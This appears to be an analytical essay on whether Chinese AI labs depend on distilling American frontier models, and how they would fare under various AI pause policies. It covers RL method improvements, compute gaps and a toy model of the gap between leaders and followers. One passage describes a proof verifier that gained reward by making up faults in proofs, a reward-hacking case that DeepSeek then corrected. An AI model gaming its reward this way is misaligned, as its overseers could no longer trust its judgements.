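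Before K3.1 Pro, Chinese labs had released little that attracted attention since K3, and American labs had just strengthened their defences against distillation. Some people in China took the quiet months as proof that Chinese labs depended on the outputs of American models. The columnist presents K3.1 Pro as the most direct counterexample.

Both sides read too much into the timing. The column says Chinese labs released only small, fast models after late July, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 13 August. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, which was not an unusual wait given the 83 days between K2.5 and K2.6.

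K3.1 Pro shows that a follower could still improve quickly after the defences tightened, but Moonshot may still have used frontier outputs. It could have collected examples before the change, got past the new defences, or used an American model to grade attempts. In any of these cases, it still had to do the reinforcement learning itself.

### A tenfold difference in compute

Followers would probably trail the leaders even if both had the same access to frontier outputs, because they have much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

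Individual models differ even more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored only 4 points higher, is 6.6 × 10^25, or about 16 times as many.

Total compute is a poor guide to a single model's score, though. Epoch AI's training compute estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 120 times the figure for K2 Thinking. Yet Grok 4, which came out four months earlier, scored less than one point higher. Leaders also use compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the compute used in one training run doesn't measure their whole advantage.

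The gap between leaders and followers is hard to interpret after a restriction on access to frontier outputs. It could widen because the leaders brought new data centres into use, or stay the same because followers replaced the lost outputs with more compute of their own. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has too. It also quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

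According to 4o4 AI's summary of his mid-2026 predictions, Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had. Frontier outputs are an obvious possible explanation, but so are better algorithms, ideas copied from the leaders, and the tuning of models to popular benchmarks. Lambert thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

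### Why the estimates differ

The US agencies consider distillation central to the accused companies' work, Lambert considers it useful but not crucial, and the Zyphra writer doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without American models. Only Epoch AI's estimate, a saving of several times the compute but probably not ten, is precise enough to calculate with. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a fourfold saving would offset log 4 / log 10, or about 60%, of the capability lost to a tenfold compute disadvantage. That would be a large contribution, but the followers would have to make up the other 40% in other ways.

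Epoch AI and the Zyphra writer may both be right, because a lab without frontier outputs could make up for them by spending more, without losing much time. The agencies' claim is the hardest to reconcile with R1-Zero and with what happened after o1. The claim is more believable for coding and agentic work, which the accused labs mostly targeted.

The history of the gap can't settle the disagreement, because different explanations fit the same scores. Suppose a follower improves by 12 points in the year before a restriction and by 12 again in the year after. Frontier outputs may never have mattered to it, or they may have supplied 4 of the first 12 points, and the lab made up the loss with more reinforcement learning, a larger base model or outputs from a different company.

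The timing of the restrictions is another problem. Leaders tighten access when they suspect copying and see followers catching up, so a follower tends to be improving quickly already when a restriction begins. Its later progress may come from work started before the restriction.

None of these restrictions stopped followers' progress completely, which would have been obvious, but a moderate slowdown would be easy to miss. If a follower's progress slowed by a fifth, from 12 points a year to 9.6, its score after a year would be 2.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. That is within the margin of error for K3's score, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, or about 2.5 points either way.

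## Do followers find their own methods or wait for the leader's?

A follower that trains without a leader's outputs may still need the leader to show it what to build. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but other labs could still see that long reasoning worked. If followers mostly wait for hints like this, they would still have an important source of progress after losing access to outputs. They need leaders even less if they mostly find their own methods.

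### Repairing GRPO

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint gave other labs a method but left out many of its settings. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47% using the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the fixes that raised the team's score to 50%.

| Change, in the order the team added it | Effect | AIME 2024 (%) |
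|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Good reasoning no longer counts as wrong for running out of space | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Unlikely tokens can gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | The model learns to finish in time | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Long answers no longer count for less per token | 42 |
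| Replace uninformative groups | Every group contains both right and wrong answers | 50 |

Of DAPO's changes, the one that helped most was replacing groups of answers to the same problem that were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, more groups are entirely right and the model learns nothing from them, so DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both right and wrong answers.

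DAPO's clipping change addresses a loss of variety. With the usual limit of a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2% before clipping takes effect. DAPO allows 1.28%. The difference compounds, so over ten batches the ceiling rises to about 12 times the original probability instead of 6. DeepSeek had used a far looser limit for R1, so DAPO's change may be partly a rediscovery.

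DAPO scored only 3 points higher than DeepSeek, or about one AIME problem. Its team used half as many training steps, but that count excludes the attempts they discarded. If they discarded half of their groups of attempts, they generated about as many attempts as DeepSeek did.

MiniMax had a different problem with clipping. It reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that GRPO failed to make its model reason at length, and traces the failure to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". These words often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, but the base model rarely wrote them. If the first update on a batch doubles the probability of "Wait" from 0.1% to 0.2%, the increase exceeds the 20% limit, so the word has no effect on the other 15 updates that MiniMax made from the same batch.

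MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the token's weight instead of ignoring the token. With a cap of 1.5, for example, "Wait" would keep influencing every update, at one and a half times the weight of a token whose probability hadn't changed. MiniMax acknowledges that the cap makes the updates slightly biased. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps.

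Alibaba's Qwen team had trouble training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In one such model, about 10% of the experts handling the same response were different after a single update, which made the probabilities of individual tokens fluctuate. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, report that training with GRPO could collapse, and that returning to an earlier saved copy of the model often didn't fix it.

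Their method, GSPO, judges each response as a whole. If ρ_1 to ρ_n are the probability ratios of a response's n tokens, GSPO uses their geometric mean:

s = (ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_n)^(1/n).

If one token out of 10,000 doubles in probability and the others stay the same, that token's ratio is 2 but s is only 1.00007. Because s moves so little, the team could set tight limits, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. When a response crosses the relevant limit, GSPO drops the whole response. This discards about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO's clipping does, yet the model learned faster in the team's test. Zheng and colleagues show the faster learning only as training curves. Alibaba used GSPO for its later Qwen3 models.

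GSPO's success probably comes from its clipping, which may be a simpler explanation than its inventors had in mind. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training the same Qwen model with and without GSPO's weighting of whole responses, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

DeepSeek dealt with the shifting experts differently. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the lab records which experts each token used when the model wrote a response, and uses the same ones in training. It has done this since March 2025 and still used GRPO for its V4 models in 2026. The Qwen team had tried a similar fix but found that it took extra memory and communication between chips.

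Other researchers now treat these methods as standard tools. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for all of its training, *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses CISPO's update as a baseline, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO.

### Making long reasoning cheaper

Generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a lab short of chips gains a lot if long responses need less compute. Much of the compute for a long response goes to attention, the part of a model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. An ordinary model writing the 100,000th token compares it with all 99,999 before it. It also has to store data about each of them in memory, in the KV cache. Doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

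DeepSeek introduced latent attention with its V2 model in 2024. The method compresses the stored data for each token into a shorter vector and, as *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, caches only that vector. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that it needs far less memory than standard attention and performs better.

Latent attention makes each entry smaller, but the model still has to process all of them. For V3.2, DeepSeek added sparse attention, in which a small component scores every earlier token using little compute, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. In a text of 128K tokens, that is one in 64. DeepSeek added this to an existing model by training it on about 946 billion more tokens, 6% of the number used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and the modified model scored four points higher than its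 predecessor on one outside test of long documents.

MiniMax took a different approach in M1, where seven of every eight layers use lightning attention, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing list of tokens. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs less than half of R1's compute to generate 64,000 tokens and about a quarter to generate 100,000. M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost of about $535,000.

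### The main methods of 2026

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek describes reducing the number of cache entries as well as their size. Some layers merge every four entries into one and use only the most relevant results. Others merge every 128 and use all the results, which turns a million tokens into about 7,800 entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its cache, although it uses more parameters per token. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common older design would need. The drawback, as Raschka points out, is that the model can use older text only in compressed form.

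DeepSeek also changed how information passes between layers. Other researchers had proposed hyper-connections, which carry several parallel copies of the signal through the network and mix them at every layer. DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers made training unstable. If each of the larger V4 model's 61 layers amplified the signal by 10%, it would end up about 335 times as strong. DeepSeek's version restricts the mixing so that it cannot amplify the signal.

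V4's grading method matters more for independence because it is a direct substitute for using a frontier model as a grader. On tasks with no checkable answer, the model grades its own attempts against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to answer and grade at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

Moonshot redesigned its network for Kimi K3. Most of K3's attention is a form of linear attention that Moonshot developed, and each layer can draw more on some earlier layers than others instead of adding them all together equally. K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot says in its launch post that these changes, together with better data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the "unconventional techniques" surprised many people, so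 Moonshot was probably not using familiar methods.

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would make up for about 40% of a tenfold compute disadvantage, provided the leaders did not become more efficient themselves. But the leaders are also improving their methods, and they can read about Moonshot's.

### New abilities or cheaper ones?

Most of these methods achieve known abilities more efficiently. DAPO and CISPO match earlier scores in fewer training steps, and sparse attention aims to maintain quality at a lower price. M1 could take in a million tokens, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could already do.

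But more efficient training can also give a lab with a fixed number of chips a better model. DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models partly to inefficient attention and partly to too little compute for post-training. It used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training, and says the resulting model performed comparably to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

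The followers say they are still behind, even with their own methods. DeepSeek wrote in late 2025 that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and later judged V4's reasoning to be three to six months behind the best. Moonshot says K3's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Has a follower ever been first?

The best candidate is a model that checks its own mathematical proofs. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because a program can't easily check them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek got round this. (This is a different Shao from the one behind *Spurious Rewards*.)

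DeepSeek had one of its own models write proofs for olympiad-style problems, and mathematicians gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It then trained a verifier to predict those scores. At first, the verifier could get the full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it made up the proof's faults. So DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

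The verifier then supplied the rewards for a model that writes and assesses its own proofs. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If a proof fails completely, the model gets nothing for rating it perfect but can still get up to 24% of the full reward for rating it a failure. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians with automatic scoring.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek published the model and the method. The method extends reinforcement learning without a frontier teacher to a kind of problem that R1-Zero's training couldn't cover.

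However, Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the same olympiad in July 2025, four months earlier, with an internal version of its Deep Think system. Shao and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that language models can check complex proofs. On a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, DeepSeek's model beat Deep Think on the easier half and came close on the harder half.

Other firsts by followers follow the same pattern.

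| Follower's first | What leaders had already shown |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: an openly published model close to o1's level, with its training method | o1, September 2024 |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025: a large open-weight reasoning model that combines two kinds of attention | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted equally long inputs |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025: an openly published model that checks its own proofs | Deep Think's olympiad result, July 2025 |
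| Kimi K3, July 2026: an open model ahead of every closed one at building web pages | Closed models could already build them |

The K3 entry comes from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter post by genaiassembling. It describes K3 as the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding test. K3 also leads on a few other benchmarks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 42% on SWE-Marathon's long coding tasks, compared with 35% for Fable 5. But Moonshot notes that Fable hit "fallbacks" on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score. K3's higher scores are on kinds of work that leaders' models could already do.

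Followers may also get credit for methods that a leader found earlier and kept secret. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI had concealed key details of o1, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic used something like sparse attention before DeepSeek did. Followers may therefore be less original than they look, but they are no less independent, because a lab that works out an unpublished method didn't need the leader for it.

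### What a demonstration is worth

Followers' work after o1 is the strongest evidence that they take their direction from the leader. DeepSeek already had the GRPO algorithm, but its published experiment with GRPO used short responses. After o1, it used the same algorithm to train a model to reason at length. DeepSeek may already have been heading that way, but it acknowledges that o1 came first. MiniMax and the DAPO team also present their work as following o1 and R1.

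Epoch AI compares fast following to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible and put effort into it. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks. If so, the approach was easy to copy for a lab that already had strong models and plenty of chips.

A lab has less searching to do when a rival has shown what works. Suppose it has five equally promising ideas, only one of which works. Finding that one takes three tests on average, but only one test if a rival's product reveals which it is. A demonstration also gives a lab reason to persist. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning, on smaller base models, failed. A team might give up at that point, but it will probably try a larger model if it knows the approach has worked elsewhere.

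Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, and before DeepMind published its paper, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design, but not the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Epoch AI read RoseTTAFold's accuracy from a published chart as 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold also used perhaps half the training compute. So the team reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy knowing only the broad design, and the missing details or the smaller amount of compute may explain the difference.

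### Why new ideas favour the leaders

Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute can find new methods faster than the leaders. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with ten times as much can test many more ideas. Some ideas, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help more at larger scale, so a small lab may gain less from them. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

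The record supports this view, since OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. But the record is also biased towards ideas that became famous because a rich lab scaled them up. Epoch AI itself gives two reasons for the opposite view. A shortage of chips pushes labs to find more efficient methods, such as latent attention and GRPO, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute when the training run is small.

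Followers could also find fewer new methods than leaders and still find enough to keep improving. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and presents this as evidence that copying doesn't remove the need for research. This spending also means that these labs already have their own research programmes, which they could continue without a leader's outputs.

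### Borrowing in both directions

Leaders and other American companies also use followers' ideas. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a modified version of GRPO and the prompt template from R1-Zero. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. That shows the models are useful, but Microsoft's case is better evidence that Chinese research helps American labs train their own models.

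DeepSeek used a technique from OpenAI to limit extreme values inside V4. It also replaced V3.2's final stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, partly following work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities that its teachers assign to each token. The teachers were DeepSeek's own specialist models, so the distillation did not use another lab's outputs.

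Followers also borrow a lot from each other. MiniMax took its filtering of uninformative groups from DAPO. Moonshot used a version of DeepSeek's latent attention in K3, and DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimiser that Moonshot had helped adapt for large models. None of this borrowing depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes or sells.

### What would still reach followers without outputs?

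If leaders cut off every output but changed nothing else, followers would lose traces, answers, grades and help with coding. Their own models could replace some of the coding help. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the work of optimising low-level GPU code.

Followers would still have papers and open-weight models, and much of the detailed advice on training reasoning models already comes from other followers. Hiring from leading labs would help some followers more than others. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from leading labs to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Mistral can therefore probably learn more from new hires than Moonshot, which is based in China.

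Followers would also still see what leaders' products could do. DeepSeek followed both o1 and Deep Think's olympiad result after about four months. That is no longer than followers' typical lag behind the best public models in 2026, so losing access to outputs may not make followers much slower at reproducing this kind of advance. But these are famous successes, and nobody keeps a list of the demonstrations that followers failed to reproduce.

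Demonstrations are also more useful for some advances than for others. OpenAI could describe the idea behind o1 in a sentence, and a rival with a good base model could act on it. A model good at long software projects may owe its skill to thousands of training environments and small fixes, and rivals can learn little about those by watching it work. This may be another reason the labs that Anthropic accused mostly targeted coding and agentic work.

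## Would followers stall if the leader paused?

People use "pause" for three policies. In a training pause, the leader stops making more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has. In a release halt, the leader keeps training but doesn't let outsiders use the new models. In an access cut-off, the leader takes its existing models off the market. The table shows what followers could still use under each policy.

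| What a follower could use | Training pause | Release halt | Access cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, code and traces from existing models | Yes | Yes | Only what it has already collected |
| Outputs of better models | None exist | Only if someone leaks or steals the model | Only if someone leaks or steals the model |
| Frontier models as graders and programming assistants | Yes, at today's level | Yes, at today's level | No |
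| AI-written text on the web | Yes, but the leader's text stops improving | Yes, but the leader's text stops improving | Mostly existing pages and text from other labs' models |
| News of what better models can do | Little | Yes, if the leader announces its results | Yes, if the leader keeps training and announces its results |

Some proposals for a training pause would probably let followers get more frontier outputs than before, at lower prices. For example, *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of ideas from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, begins with a temporary rule that companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The leaders would stop improving their models but have far more capacity to sell.

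Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after they finished training it. The public would then probably get new models before their developers could use them for research, which AI Futures Project counts as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But a follower in another country could use the model for its own research months before the leader could.

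If the leader stopped releasing models, followers wouldn't get better outputs to learn from, but they could still hear about its results. DeepSeek built its proof-checking model after Google DeepMind announced an olympiad result from an internal system. A leader that wanted to give followers no hints would therefore have to keep its results secret too.

Cutting off access would take the most away from followers, but it is the hardest option to enforce. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that anyone who can see a model's outputs, including a legitimate customer, can turn them into training data. Anthropic says Chinese labs have already got round its refusal to sell Claude in China. To work, a cut-off might have to apply to nearly everyone, which would cost the leader most of its revenue.

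### A simple model of a pause

A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on where a follower's progress comes from. The numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the follower trails by a steady 5 points, about the gap when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The follower gains h points a year from its own work. It also gains k points a year for every point of the gap, because a leader that is further ahead has more to teach it. The follower's total pace is

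h + k × gap.

The gap stays at 5 points only if the follower also gains 14 points a year, so h + 5k = 14 and k = (14 − h) / 5.

If h is 14, the follower is fully independent and k is zero. If h is 7, half its progress comes from the leader and k is 1.4. If h is 0, all of it does and k is 2.8, which is the strong form of the pause claim.

Now suppose the leader stops training but keeps its models on sale.

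- With h at 14, the follower covers the 5 points in about 4.3 months.
- With h at 7, it starts at 14 points a year but slows down as it catches up and has less to learn. Its gap after t years is 10e^(−1.4t) − 5, which reaches zero after about six months.
- With h at 0, its gap is 5e^(−2.8t). This shrinks to 1.2 points after six months but never reaches zero.

If the leader also withdraws access, the follower gains only h points a year. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if h is 7, and it gains nothing if h is 0.

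In a release halt, the follower catches up with the leader's public models as it would in a training pause, but the leader's private models keep gaining 14 points a year. The table compares the three policies, assuming a follower gains only h points a year once it passes the best model it can learn from.

| Follower's own pace (h) | Training pause: time to catch up | Training pause: position after a year | Training pause plus access cut-off: time to catch up | Release halt: gap to the leader's private model after a year |
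|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.3 months | 9.0 points ahead | 4.3 months | 5.0 points |
| 7 | 6 months | 3.5 points ahead | 8.6 months | 10.5 points |
| 0 | Never | 0.3 points behind | Never | 14.3 points |

Before the pause, these followers can't be told apart by their scores, because each one trails by 5 points and gains 14 points a year. Every value of h from 0 to 14 has a matching k that gives this result. So even an exact measurement of the gap can't show whether followers would stall.

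*America First* raises the puzzle that some people who say China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down also say that Chinese labs make progress by copying American models. In the model, both claims can be true of a half-dependent follower, even though they seem to conflict. With h at 7, the follower loses half its usual pace by the time it catches up, and it still passes the leader after six months.

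### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most current proposals would slow the leaders' progress without stopping it. In the model, a leader that slows to r points a year can stay ahead indefinitely if r is greater than h. The gap settles at (r − h) / k, where the follower's pace matches the leader's.

If the leader halves its pace to 7 points a year, it takes two years instead of one to gain 14 points, which gives it an extra year for safety work. After those two years, a follower with h at 0 is 2.5 points behind and has slowed to the leader's new pace. A follower with h at 7 has almost caught up, and a fully independent follower is 9 points ahead.

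So a follower's own pace matters more than whether it would stall completely. A follower could make progress without the leader, but slowly enough that the leader could still take extra time.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Ideas and outputs are lumped together.** An access cut-off stops outputs but not published research or news of what is possible, so a follower might lose less than the model suggests.
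- **There is no delay.** Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a training run might take. A follower's first release after a pause could therefore rely on outputs it had collected earlier.
- **The follower's own pace doesn't change.** A lab could raise it by buying more chips or paying for expert data. It could also speed up its research by using its own better models, or slow down once nobody ahead of it is showing what works.

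### How fast could followers go alone?

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question for pacing is what the gap between the United States and China would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into "homegrown" ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable.

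Their division is close to the one between h and k, but they count smuggled chips as American help, and those chips would keep working through a pause. So would training environments a lab had already bought and researchers who had already returned to China. For predicting what happens in a pause, all of these count toward the follower's own pace.

In one of the few estimates of that outcome, AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months, China would progress at half its usual pace on average. In the model, this corresponds to h of about 3 if the existing American models stayed on sale, or 7 if China lost access to them too. The group gives no calculation for its estimate, and these figures are derived from it, so they don't add evidence for it.

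Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If progress is proportional to research speed, and the leader's 14 points a year all come from its own work, the follower would gain about 7 points a year from its own work (14 / 1.9).

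The figure would be lower for smaller labs. Parrack's numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. With a tenfold difference in compute, which is closer to what MiniMax or Zhipu AI faces, the leader would be about 3.2 times as fast and the follower's own pace would be 4 to 5 points a year.

These estimates all fall between a complete stall and full speed. They depend heavily on judgement, but the technical evidence also makes a complete stall unlikely, because followers already do their own reinforcement learning and could replace frontier traces with some extra compute.

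Fedasiuk reaches a similar conclusion, though he is much less sympathetic to the Chinese labs. He wants the US government to punish them for fraud, but expects that ending their attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. As evidence of independent work, he cites the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's development of groups of cooperating AI agents. These examples don't show how often followers would find new methods if nobody were ahead of them.

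### Substitute teachers

A follower that lost access to frontier models could use one of its own models as a teacher, as Microsoft did, with each model generating the starting traces for the next. This mostly transfers existing ability, so further progress would have to come from stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The method also works best where a program can check the answers. For writing, advice and similar tasks, the lab could have the model grade its own attempts, as DeepSeek did with V4, but the model may miss its own mistakes.

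A lab whose own models are weak could download an open-weight one. By Raschka's measure, replacing the best closed teacher with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, would have set a lab back about three months of progress in early December 2026. The setback could be larger in coding and other agentic work, where Chinese labs have sought the most help from American models.

An open-weight teacher has two advantages over a closed one. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a lab has already downloaded. The lab can also use the strict form of distillation, because it can see the teacher's full token probabilities. (This is simplest if the teacher and student divide text into tokens in the same way.)

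The main drawback is that the lab has to run the teacher on its own chips, while an API customer uses the leader's. The amount of computing looks manageable for fine-tuning data. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, and each parameter takes roughly two operations. Generating 130 billion tokens, the low estimate for what MiniMax took from Claude, would therefore need about 2.7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the share of chip time would be several times higher, but a lab that trains large models could still spare the chips.

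Chinese organisations nonetheless still go to some trouble to get outputs from American models. AsiaOne reports that their methods are increasingly sophisticated and that China wants to offset tighter limits on chips. This suggests that these organisations don't regard open-weight models as a full replacement, at least while they can access the American ones.

The supply of new open-weight models isn't guaranteed either. Epoch AI notes that companies often change their minds about openness, and that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the best followers kept their models private during a pause, weaker labs would have to use older teacher models.

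Open-weight models also help weaker followers more than the strongest one. Zhipu AI can learn from Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot has no better open model to learn from. Moonshot might still gain from models that are better than its own at particular skills. To improve further in its strongest areas, it would have to rely on its own research, larger base models and more reinforcement learning. So the gap between followers might narrow during a pause, with the others' progress then depending on how fast the strongest one improves.

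### Can a leader afford to pause if followers keep going?

A pause could still make sense for the United States even if followers didn't stall. Parrack thinks the country seems to have room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers that advantage more durable than a research lead of a few months. American labs could slow to China's research speed, which would take only a fraction of their chips, and use the rest for safety work and serving customers.

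He gives an example in which China spends half its compute on research. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, each country spends half a unit on research. That leaves the United States with 8.5 units for running AI models and China with 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. (If three American labs each spent half a unit separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1.)

The example assumes that equal research speed means equal progress. But a follower that also learns from the leader's outputs would progress faster than its own research alone would allow, and close the gap. Parrack accepts part of this problem, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights. He says slower development would give American labs time to improve their security.

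AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could increase the American lead. If a company races to a very capable model while its security is poor, China might steal the model almost immediately. If the company gets there later with better security, it might keep the model to itself for longer.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. By AI Futures Project's estimate, a complete American halt of that length would outlast the lead. Both of Amodei's claims could hold only if American labs slowed down without stopping, or if the United States slowed China down as well.

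In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he says companies must slow down. He also supports export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. In the model, fewer chips would lower h and less distillation would lower k, so both measures would give the leader more room to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

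Others at AI Futures Project want to go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Under this plan, a follower's own pace determines how long the United States can wait for a deal.

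American politicians oppose even a temporary halt. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. His objection depends on Chinese labs being able to keep advancing without better American models to learn from.

Qi's article, in the state-run Global Times, also shows how Chinese commentators see the debate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, says American companies want a slowdown because China is catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he predicts, because each wants its rivals to stop while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the safety argument a cover for companies whose huge investments haven't given them a decisive lead. Neither addresses whether Chinese labs would progress more slowly without American models.

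In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) raises a similar concern about motives. He observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and he doubts that AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves. A company in first place could gain from an agreement that froze everyone's position. But it would gain much less from slowing down alone if followers kept going, so the charge of self-interest is strongest against the parts of Amodei's plan that would restrain other labs.

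### Anthropic's delay as a test

Anthropic has now slowed down slightly on its own. In a passage of his November essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues, and existing Claude models stay on sale.

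Anthropic has combined a short, partial training pause with a release halt of uncertain length. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, which now looks too strong, though the slowdown is small. Lifland reports that his group's forecasting model estimates the training pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is probably so short because research hasn't stopped, so the model that Anthropic starts training in January can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime.

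Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues it while AI takes over more of the research. In that case, Lifland's median estimates are that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. For a wait of that length, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

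None of this is likely to show how dependent followers are. Suppose every leader had stopped all progress for six weeks while keeping its models on sale. In the simple model, a fully independent follower would gain 1.6 points in that time and a fully dependent one 1.4. The difference is about a tenth of the margin of error on Kimi K3's score. The pause would have to last about eight months for the two followers' scores to differ by 5 points, the full width of that margin.

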